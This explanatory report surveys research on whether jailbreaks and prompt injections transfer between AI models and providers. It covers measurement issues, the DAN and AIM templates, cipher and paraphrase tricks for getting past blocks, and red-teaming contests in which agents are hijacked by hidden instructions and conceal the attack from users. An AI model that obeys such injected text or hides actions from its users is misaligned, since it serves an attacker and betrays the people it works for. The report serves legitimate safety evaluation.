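# Do human-written jailbreaks work across AI models and providers?

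## What it means for a jailbreak to transfer, and how transfer is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are unreadable strings that a search program found by trial and error. Others are ordinary writing in which a person invents a story, a role, a pretext or a code. A jailbreak transfers when someone finds or selects it on one model (the source) and it also succeeds on another (the target).

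Transfer between companies matters in practice because an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on a model that runs on their own computer and then use it against a commercial service. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes this danger. Transfer also matters scientifically, because if one text breaks models that rival companies trained separately, those models may well share a weakness.

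A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then trains it further to act as an assistant. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of refusals or reward the responses that raters prefer, and often do both. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, not a fixed rule, so it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next.

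Many companies add external filters, separate programs or models that check a deployed model's inputs and outputs and can block them. So an attack on a commercial chatbot may have to get past both the model's own refusals and a filter. Researchers often work with open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download and run without a filter. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude series, are available only through the provider's service.

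### Words, templates and techniques

"This jailbreak works on other models too" can mean several things. It may mean that a prompt that broke one model also works when pasted unchanged into another. It may mean that a template works, meaning a fixed text with a slot for any request. Or it may mean only that a technique works, such as role play, persuasion, or writing the request in a cipher, with new wording for each model.

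Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a related distinction between an attack instance, which is one transformation of a harmful request, and a jailbreaking method, which is a procedure for producing such transformations. In the automated method PAIR, for example, one language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. If PAIR succeeds on five models, all five are vulnerable to repeated rephrasing, but that result doesn't show whether the prompt that worked on one would work on the other four, because PAIR may have found a different weakness in each.

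Reusing a jailbreak's exact words is therefore the more demanding test. If the text works unchanged on a second model, both models must react alike to at least that text. They may still share the underlying weakness if it fails, because a company can train its next model against a well-known text. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, suspected something similar when two sets of optimised strings worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B.

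Transfer is also different from universality. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works for many different harmful requests on one model, though the word could also be read as "works on every model". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking as the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards. In this attack, a program searches for a prefix that gets harmful questions past a filter. The researchers work at Anthropic and ran the attack against that company's filters. They did not test whether it transfers, meaning whether the same prefixes would get past another provider's filters. A jailbreak can also transfer well without being universal, for example if it gets ten companies' models to answer one harmful request but doesn't work for other requests.

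### Attack success rate and transfer rate

The basic measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = attacks that succeed ÷ attacks tried

An attack success rate (ASR) is unambiguous when each harmful request is tried once, but usually not when it is tried several times. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published ASRs tend to count a request as a success if any attempt at it worked, rather than counting each attempt separately.

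The transfer rate looks only at attacks that already worked somewhere:

Transfer rate from A to B = attacks that succeed on both A and B ÷ attacks that succeed on A

*SEMA* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, defines its "transfer attack success rate" as the share of prompts successful on the source model that also work on the target. It allows one attempt per request.

Other papers use the same terms for different quantities. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) takes prompts that attack methods produced on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and reports their plain ASR on each of seven other models. For one automated method, ASR ranged from 87% on ChatGLM3 to 29% on Llama 3.1. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines a "transferability rate" that averages, over a set of prompts, how often a large model and a small one both produce a violating answer. The meaning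 of that average depends heavily on which prompts are in the set.

Suppose that researchers try 100 jailbreak prompts once each on two models. Forty break model A, sixty break model B, and thirty break both.

| | Breaks B | Does not break B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not break A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The transfer rate from A to B is 30/40, or 75%, and from B to A it is 30/60, or 50%. Both rates count the same thirty prompts that broke both models. The rates differ only because B is easier to break, so they don't show that A's jailbreaks are more portable than B's. Dividing those thirty prompts by all 100 would give a rate of 30%.

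If success on A were unrelated to success on B, we would expect 24 prompts (40% of 60%) to break both models. The actual overlap is 30, or 1.25 times the number expected by chance. This ratio equals the transfer rate divided by the target's own ASR. Unlike the transfer rate, it is the same in both directions, since 75/60 and 50/40 both equal 1.25.

A transfer rate means little without the target's own success rate on the full set of prompts. If 75% of all the prompts break the target, a 75% transfer rate is no evidence of a shared weakness. A 25% transfer rate suggests one if only 5% of all the prompts break the target, because it is five times the rate expected by chance. The target's own rate is often missing. For example, researchers may test the target only on attacks that already worked in a red-teaming competition, where people compete to break models. Without a record of the failed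 attacks, they can't calculate the target's rate on the full set.

The ratio can't exceed one divided by the target's ASR, which is 1.67 for model B, and for a model that nearly every prompt breaks, it will be close to 1 whatever the two models share. It can also exceed 1 because of differences between the requests. Suppose that half of the 100 prompts ask for something fairly mild and half for something severe. The mild prompts succeed 60% of the time on model A and 90% on model B, and the severe ones succeed 20% of the time on A and 30% on B. Within each half, success on one model is unrelated to success on the other. The expected overlap is then 27 mild prompts and 3 severe ones, which adds up to the 30 in the table. The whole excess over chance comes from both models complying more often with mild requests, and none of it comes from the jailbreaks.

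Real test sets do contain such requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from a large comparison of jailbreak methods, including a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. The models in that comparison had complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. A study of transfer should therefore also test both models on the requests alone, and ideally compare outcomes for each request rather than in aggregate.

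### What repeated tries do to the numbers

Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may work later. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 10% and K = 10 this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Suppose two models are unrelated, and every prompt has a 10% chance per try of jailbreaking each one. The transfer rate is 10% with one try on each model and 65% with ten. The overlap is what chance predicts in both cases, but a reader who sees only the second figure could easily conclude that most jailbreaks carry over. The comparison is even more misleading when the source gets one try and the target gets ten, because the two ASRs then measure different things.

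The formula applies to a single prompt and gives wrong answers when used with an average ASR. An average of 10% might mean that every prompt works a tenth of the time, so ten tries give 65%. It might also mean that ten prompts in a hundred always work and the other ninety never do, so ten tries still give 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this difference when they sampled 49 answers per request from two Llama 2 models. As they raised the randomness setting, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the share of requests with at least one success climbed. More requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

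Repeating a harmful request can eventually get a model to comply, which can be mistaken for the effect of a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording, with no attack. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, a fairly strict automated judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while the researchers' own informal reading found one for about 42%. This is a small, old model and a short list of requests, so the exact percentages won't carry over to current systems. Still, an experimenter who gives a borrowed jailbreak many tries on a target should give the bare request equally many.

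Luck also affects which attacks count as successful on the source model. A prompt that worked once in a hundred tries is listed as "successful" alongside one that works every time. The first prompt would usually fail if replayed on the same model, so its failure on a different model isn't evidence that the two models differ. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack several times against its target and counting the success rate as part of the attack's quality. Angell and colleagues likewise separate a jailbreak's strength (its average score over ten answers) from its success (the best of the ten). Replaying the attacks on the source model too is a useful control, because the success rate there is a reasonable upper limit on what to expect from any other model.

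### Who decides that an attack worked

Every figure so far depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The simplest judge is a program that searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. It can therefore count gibberish or an answer to a different question as a success.

Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark in response. Its judge is a language model that reads the forbidden request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

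score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing at all.

The StrongREJECT paper tested its judge against ratings of 1,361 answers by five people, taking the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85. HarmBench, a rival judge from the same period, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so the problem is crude judges rather than automated judging in general.

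A crude judge can make a jailbreak appear to transfer when it doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three open-weight models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, including translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching counted the translation attack as successful on 92%, 100% and 96% of requests, respectively, while a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions gave 2%, 6% and 0%. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, they found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. The behavior the three models share seems to be treating foreign text as a translation exercise, rather than complying with the request. The strict judge was a different model from the one Souly and colleagues validated, and nobody checked it separately, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 90 points.

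Judges also can't be ranked on a single scale of strictness. A third judge in the same study, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored an attack built on nested fictional scenes at 0% success on all three models, while the StrongREJECT-style judge scored it at 30%, 32% and 50%.

Comparisons between providers face a further difficulty, because models from different companies refuse in different styles and a judge may read one style better than another. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

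reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Its mistakes run in different directions, so it reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other. They also cite a real case: two judges in an earlier study often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models. The remedy is to check the judge against human ratings separately for each target, which few studies do.

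### Whether the answer is any good

Even a judge like StrongREJECT can only estimate whether an answer would help someone, since few people can tell a good recipe for a weapon from a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They took questions with known answers, in school mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, either by instruction or by further training. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

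tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

Only questions that the jailbroken model actually answers count towards the second accuracy, so the tax is separate from the success rate.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Attacks that put many example dialogues in the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from about 94 correct answers in 100 to about 8. The highest loss in the study was 92%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded math problems to be about topics such as bombs, to trigger the model's own safety training, and the loss reached 26%. The tax was no smaller for larger Llama models.

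Zhu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about newer models in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of biology questions. Based on the accuracies listed for each set, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Opus's losses varied widely by set. It lost between nothing and about 6% on four sets, but on the fifth, which covers multi-step DNA cloning, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of about a quarter. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks with tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

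These findings conflict less than they seem to. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the question, and the 2026 study contains no attacks of that kind. Of its 28 jailbreaks, 19 are ciphers. Much of the difficulty with ciphers is decoding the question, so it isn't surprising that stronger models lose less. Every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than a tenth of its accuracy under the non-cipher attacks that the paper plots in detail, which include role play and false instructions. The study covers only one company's models and harmless questions, and its authors expect the pattern to hold elsewhere but haven't shown that it does. Still, it is now hard to dismiss a successful jailbreak of a leading model by assuming the answers must be poor.

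The cipher results also suggest that a jailbreak can fail to transfer because the target model cannot decode it. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, could not. An experimenter who took a jailbreak written in one of these ciphers from Opus to Haiku, and scored it for useful answers, would record a failure and might wrongly attribute it to better safety training.

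## Public jailbreak prompts tried on several chatbots

Users began posting jailbreaks online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most were templates, and the best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which asks the chatbot to play a character that has no rules. Anyone could copy a template, add a forbidden question and paste it into another company's chatbot. In 2023 several groups of researchers did this on a large scale. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the success rates are out of date, but the studies directly test whether a jailbreak with the same wording works on different chatbots.

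### 55 prompts on six models

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because their posters had tagged them that way. Nearly four-fifths of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, which suggests that amateurs wrote most of the jailbreaks.

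The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording. Eleven groups had at least nine members, and the researchers took five prompts from each: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and tried every combination five times on each of six models. An attempt counted as a success only if the response answered the question, not if it just described the subject in general terms.

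| Model (developer) | All topics, no jailbreak | All topics, average prompt | All topics, best prompt | Illegal activity, no jailbreak | Illegal activity, average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 54.4% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% | 11.3% | 46.8% |
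| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% | 6.7% | 52.6% |

On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time, and five of those also did so on GPT-4. One of the five had been online for over 240 days. The overlap is good evidence that jailbreaks can transfer between two models from the same company.

The "best prompt" column is weaker evidence of transfer between companies than it looks, because each figure is for whichever prompt did best on that model, and that prompt wasn't always the same. On PaLM 2 it came from a group whose prompts combine several kinds of instruction, and on GPT-4 and Vicuna it came from a group whose prompts demand profanity in every sentence. With 55 prompts to choose from, at least one was likely to do well on each model.

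Dolly answered 87.0% of the questions with a jailbreak attached, the highest average in the table, but it also answered 85.7% without one. The jailbreaks made almost no difference because Dolly hardly ever refused.

The average prompt also raised the share of questions PaLM 2 answered only slightly, by less than three percentage points, but this average combines increases on some topics with decreases on others. PaLM 2 answered 91.3% of the questions about legal opinions without a jailbreak and only 66.2% with one. Shen and colleagues read some of the answers and found that a badly designed template can make the model refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. On illegal activity, the prompts raised the share answered from 12.7% to 49.3%.

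The illegal-activity results are the study's best evidence that jailbreaks transfer between companies. Five models from four developers answered at most 13% of these questions when asked plainly, and about half with a jailbreak. Most of the prompts were written for ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, a website where uploaders must name the model they are targeting, about 90% of jailbreaks named GPT-3.5. Vicuna is a less independent test because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's output.

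### 85 prompts on four chatbots

*MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported a very different result. The researchers took 85 prompts from a website and an earlier research paper. Many prompts addressed ChatGPT by name, which could have made them fail on other chatbots for a trivial reason, so the researchers replaced the product names with each target's own. They asked 20 questions on four topics that every provider prohibited, tried each combination of prompt and question ten times, and read the answers themselves.

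The prompts succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on GPT-4, but only 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 0.40% on Google's Bard. No prompt worked consistently on Bard or Bing Chat. (The paper's counts of successes imply 1,700 tries per topic on each chatbot, while its description of the experiment implies 4,250. The true rates may therefore be lower, but the gap between the chatbots would remain.)

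To find out why, Deng and colleagues timed the responses. A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, so a longer wait usually means it wrote more before something stopped it. When a harmless question came first and a forbidden one second, Bard and Bing Chat took about as long as they did for two harmless questions, so it seems neither service screened the prompt before the model started writing. When the forbidden question came first, the rejection arrived within about five seconds, regardless of how long an answer the prompt requested. The researchers also told the model to put a forbidden word at a chosen point in its answer, and the response time roughly followed the word's position.

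They concluded that a filter outside the model monitored the answer and cut it off. The quick rejections alone don't establish this, since a model that refuses in one sentence also finishes quickly. The experiment with the forbidden word is harder to explain without a filter.

If a filter was hiding a weakness that the models shared, a jailbreak that also disguised the answer should have got through. Deng and colleagues took a public role-play template built around a character called AIM and added instructions to format the answer so that a keyword filter would miss it. This version worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat, but the paper presents it as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

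The researchers then trained Vicuna to rewrite jailbreaks, rewarding rewrites that worked on several chatbots. The new prompts succeeded 14.51% of the time on Bard and 13.63% on Bing Chat, close to the roughly 14.5% on GPT-4. When GPT-4 rephrased the old prompts without this training, the success rate on Bard was only about 2%. Bard and Bing Chat could therefore be jailbroken, but 14.51% isn't a transfer rate from ChatGPT to Bard, because the training rewarded whatever worked on the chatbots themselves.

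### Why the two studies disagree

Filters can't be the whole explanation, because the results also differ for GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks succeeded on it an average of 68.5% of the time in Shen and colleagues' study and 21.12% in Deng and colleagues'. Some of that gap comes from the questions. Shen and colleagues included political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 answered between 78% and 97% of the time without a jailbreak, and Deng and colleagues left such topics out. But the rates also differed on illegal activity, at 51.7% in Shen and colleagues' study and 21.76% in Deng and colleagues'.

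The version of the model probably mattered more. Shen and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, while Deng and colleagues used OpenAI's chatbot services, which the company could change at any time. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, makes this more plausible. It tested 78 prompts collected by late April from JailbreakChat, a website for sharing jailbreaks. On questions about illegal activities, the prompts succeeded 86.3% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 69.6% on GPT-4. GPT-4 answered none of the 25 requests on that topic made without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks were clearly what got it to answer.

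Later that year, *MASTERKEY* reported corresponding rates of 21.76% and 6.76%, using a similar number of prompts and results also judged by hand. Deng and colleagues say that many of the prompts had stopped working on newer versions. Different questions or extra protections in the chatbot services could also explain part of the drop.

The two studies may disagree about Google because they tested different targets. Shen and colleagues tested PaLM 2 through its developer interface, while Deng and colleagues tested Bard, which Google moved to a version of PaLM 2 in May 2023. If the underlying models were similar, something in the consumer product rather than the model probably explains the contrast between 49.3% and about 0.5% on illegal activity. That fits the filter explanation, though the two studies also used different prompts and questions.

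Differences in judging are a less likely cause. Different judges can produce gaps this large, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with translated requests, but Shen and colleagues reported the higher rates under written criteria that were, if anything, stricter. They required the response to answer the question, while Deng and colleagues counted an attempt to answer as a success without checking its accuracy.

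All three studies are also affected by how JailbreakChat selected its prompts. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people submitted prompts, the site vetted them briefly, and users then voted them up if they worked and down if they didn't. The most popular prompts appeared at the top. Collections from such a site consist largely of prompts that had already succeeded on ChatGPT, so we should expect lower success rates on other chatbots even if they were no safer.

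The success rate on Bard is therefore close to a transfer rate from ChatGPT, but there is no record of the failed prompts to compare it against. Popularity mattered little. Shen and colleagues tested 129 randomly chosen prompts from outside the eleven large groups on GPT-3.5, which succeeded 64.4% of the time, only slightly less often than the popular ones.

### What happens after publication

Developers can read the same websites as attackers and block the prompts they find there. Users respond by writing new versions, as they did many times with DAN.

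Liu and colleagues tested four versions of DAN, each on 40 questions with five tries per question. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of the 200 tries, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. The models answered every question on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decision-making, whatever the prompt. Excluding those topics, which made up 50 tries per version, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 tries, or 29%, and the later versions in at least 97%.

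Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI having noticed the older patterns and begun to block them. This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they tested all four versions in the same period. DAN 5.0 may once have worked as well as DAN 9.0, or it may always have been a weaker prompt.

Shen and colleagues ran a better test by trying the same 55 prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Without a jailbreak, all three versions answered about 41% of the questions. OpenAI had therefore changed how the model or the service reacted to the jailbreaks, not how cautious the model was about the questions.

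In a follow-up, the researchers attached the prompts that had stopped working to harmless questions, such as what one plus one equals, and the November version still refused. This suggests that the jailbreak's wording now triggered the refusal. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard, but an outsider can't tell whether it was new training or a separate filter.

Small changes in wording made the prompts partly effective again. Shen and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, or added random typos. Depending on the method, the average success rate on the November version rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%. For the most effective prompts, typos in a tenth of the words raised the success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI had largely blocked particular texts, but the technique behind them still worked some of the time.

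DAN may therefore fail on a new model only because of this kind of blocking, and it may work on a rival's model only because that company hasn't blocked it yet.

### Old templates on newer models

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent replay of public jailbreaks. They wanted to know whether a non-expert could pick an effective attack from the many already public. They applied 70 known jailbreaks to 15 open-weight models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released between mid-2024 and August 2025. The main test set contained 1,239 harmful requests. An automated judge scored the answers, and it agreed with about 94% of reference labels.

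Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 44% of the requests on average. The best single jailbreak raised this to 73%. AIM, the character that Deng and colleagues borrowed in 2023, was among the paper's three strongest jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues had found prompts of this type circulating as early as March 2023, so at least one old template still worked on many models more than two years later.

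Only 16 of the 70 jailbreaks reached an average success rate of 60%. Choosing at random among the ten weakest worked about 20% of the time, less than half as often as simply asking. Encoding the request as octal numbers, for example, worked 5.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker who picks a public jailbreak at random may well succeed less often than one who uses none.

The jailbreaks that worked best overall also failed badly on some models. The one with the highest overall average succeeded only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Shukla and colleagues reached 49% on the same model with a bandit algorithm, a program that tries one jailbreak per request, records whether it worked, and gradually shifts towards those that succeed. The program found less obvious jailbreaks that worked among the same 70, so testing only the famous templates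 would have badly overestimated the model's safety.

The researchers also tested whether such a program could learn on one model and attack another. After learning on Gemma 3 12B, it succeeded 87% of the time on the larger Gemma 3 27B, two percentage points less than when it learned on the larger model directly. After learning on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 88% of the time on Gemma 3 27B, so learning on another company's model worked about as well as learning on a smaller model from the same family. The program carries over a set of preferences among jailbreaks, so these figures aren't transfer rates for any single text, but they suggest that jailbreaks that work on one model in each pair tend to work on the other.

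Closed models have had much less testing of this kind. Shukla and colleagues applied preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B to xAI's Grok and succeeded 21% of the time. They describe the test as preliminary, and the results varied with the model's settings and the time of day. They report no success rate for plain requests to Grok, so we can't tell how much the jailbreaks contributed.

*JailMeter* (2026) covers more of OpenAI's models. It re-evaluates 11 published jailbreak methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models, and within each family the newer models were generally less vulnerable. Jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks, much as Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some ciphers. Several of the methods generate new wording for each request, so a decline in their success is evidence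 about how well techniques hold up over time more than about how well specific prompts do.

The closest evidence for the most recent closed models comes from newly generated attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a program repeatedly reworded requests and kept the most promising versions. Among attempts that drew a response, it succeeded 10.1% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, counting only successes that at least four of five judge models confirmed. These models can still be jailbroken, but we can't tell from this result whether a template from 2023 would work on them.

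## Red-teaming competition attacks rerun across providers

Red-teaming competitions supply newer attacks than the old public templates. Organisers offer prizes for breaking models from many companies, keep the attacks that work, and can then send the same text to every other model. Gray Swan, a security company, hosted two large such competitions, the Agent Red Teaming challenge and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and replayed thousands of the successful attacks.

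Most of these attacks are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Both contests targeted AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a calendar entry, without the user's knowledge. The agent's only mistake may be obeying the wrong person, for example by opening a garage door for a stranger rather than the owner. A jailbroken chatbot agrees to something it should refuse whoever asks. The two failures may have different causes, so these contests are indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

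### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. The organisers hid which model was which. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, and awarded $171,800 in prizes. In two of the 44 scenarios, participants tried to get a model acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records, and one acting as a hiring assistant to give a high score to an underqualified applicant.

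*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the rerun. The organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of scenario and model. That left 4,700 attacks, which they ran on 19 models. Two of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition.

When an attack was a whole conversation, the organisers removed the source model's final response and asked the target model to continue. The target saw the source's earlier replies as if it had written them. If the source had partly complied in those replies, the attack may have worked better than it would for someone starting a new conversation with the target.

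The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. The higher failure rate with ten attacks is not very surprising, because ten attacks that each had an independent 20% chance of working would break 89% of scenarios. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the researchers behind the challenge, said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

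The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are especially useful because nobody could have tuned an attack to either model during the contest. The attacks still worked on both. However, the contest did include models related to each, and attacks transferred easily between related models. The organisers give two examples: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

They also found that attacks on the hardest-to-break models tended to work on more of the other models. Attacks recorded against OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred particularly well. But o3 joined the contest late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its ASR. Participants had already had time to practise, and some probably tried attacks on o3 that had worked on other models. If so, some of the attacks recorded against o3 had already transferred before the organisers replayed them.

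One template gives clearer evidence that the same wording can work on different companies' models. It fitted in a single message and succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These five examples include no Claude or GPT model, so they don't show that the template worked on the models that resisted attacks best.

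Some attacks may also appear to transfer only because the automated judge was too lenient. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions prohibited. One participant asked it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, a hundred times, and the judge counted this as a success. Almost any model would comply with such a request. The stricter judge should have removed many of these cases before the replay.

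### Direct attacks in the same contest

The challenge also allowed direct attacks, in which the participant chatted with the agent. These are closer to jailbreaks than hidden instructions are, and they succeeded much less often.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks, ASR | Indirect attacks, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuit of an unauthorised objective | 7.0% | – |
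| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are success rates during the contest, not transfer rates. (They are higher than the 3.4% one gets by dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts, probably because the organisers calculated ASR per user session.)

Direct requests for prohibited content, at 4.8%, come closest to what this report calls a jailbreak. Some of those requests broke a rule that the agent's operator had written, such as the ban on French, rather than one from the model's safety training. The organisers' transfer results combine direct and indirect attacks, so there is no separate transfer rate for attacks that resemble ordinary jailbreaks.

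### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second contest used only indirect attacks. Gray Swan published the results in March 2026, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) summarises them. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. ASR ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked providers to switch off their external filters, so the results are about the models themselves.

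An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its messages to the user met certain conditions, usually that they gave no hint of the attack. The second requirement greatly reduced the number of successful attacks on some models. Opus 4.5, for example, took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts but met the other conditions in only about a quarter of those. An attack that hijacks a second model therefore counts as a failed transfer if that model mentions the suspicious instruction to the user.

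The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of scenario and source model. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 original models and two new ones, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with reasoning mode off. Models that couldn't process images received only 2,449 of the attacks, because the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen require image input.

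The share of attacks that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It was 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

These averages include attacks that participants originally found on the target itself, which matters most for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% amounts to about 67 successful attacks. Participants found 44 of the attacks on Opus, and at least half of those worked on it again, so at most about 45 of the 2,635 attacks found on other models (1.7%) worked on Opus. More than 10% of the 150 attacks found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also worked on Opus. Excluding all 150, the rate is at most about 1.2% for the remaining attacks, nearly all of which were found on other companies' models.

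The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, the next generation. Only the Gemini 2.5 Pro figure includes attacks first found on the model being tested, but that can't explain most of the gap. Even if all 344 of those attacks had worked again, the other attacks would still have worked about 37% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The full transfer table breaks the results down by source and target. These are some of the main results:

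| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

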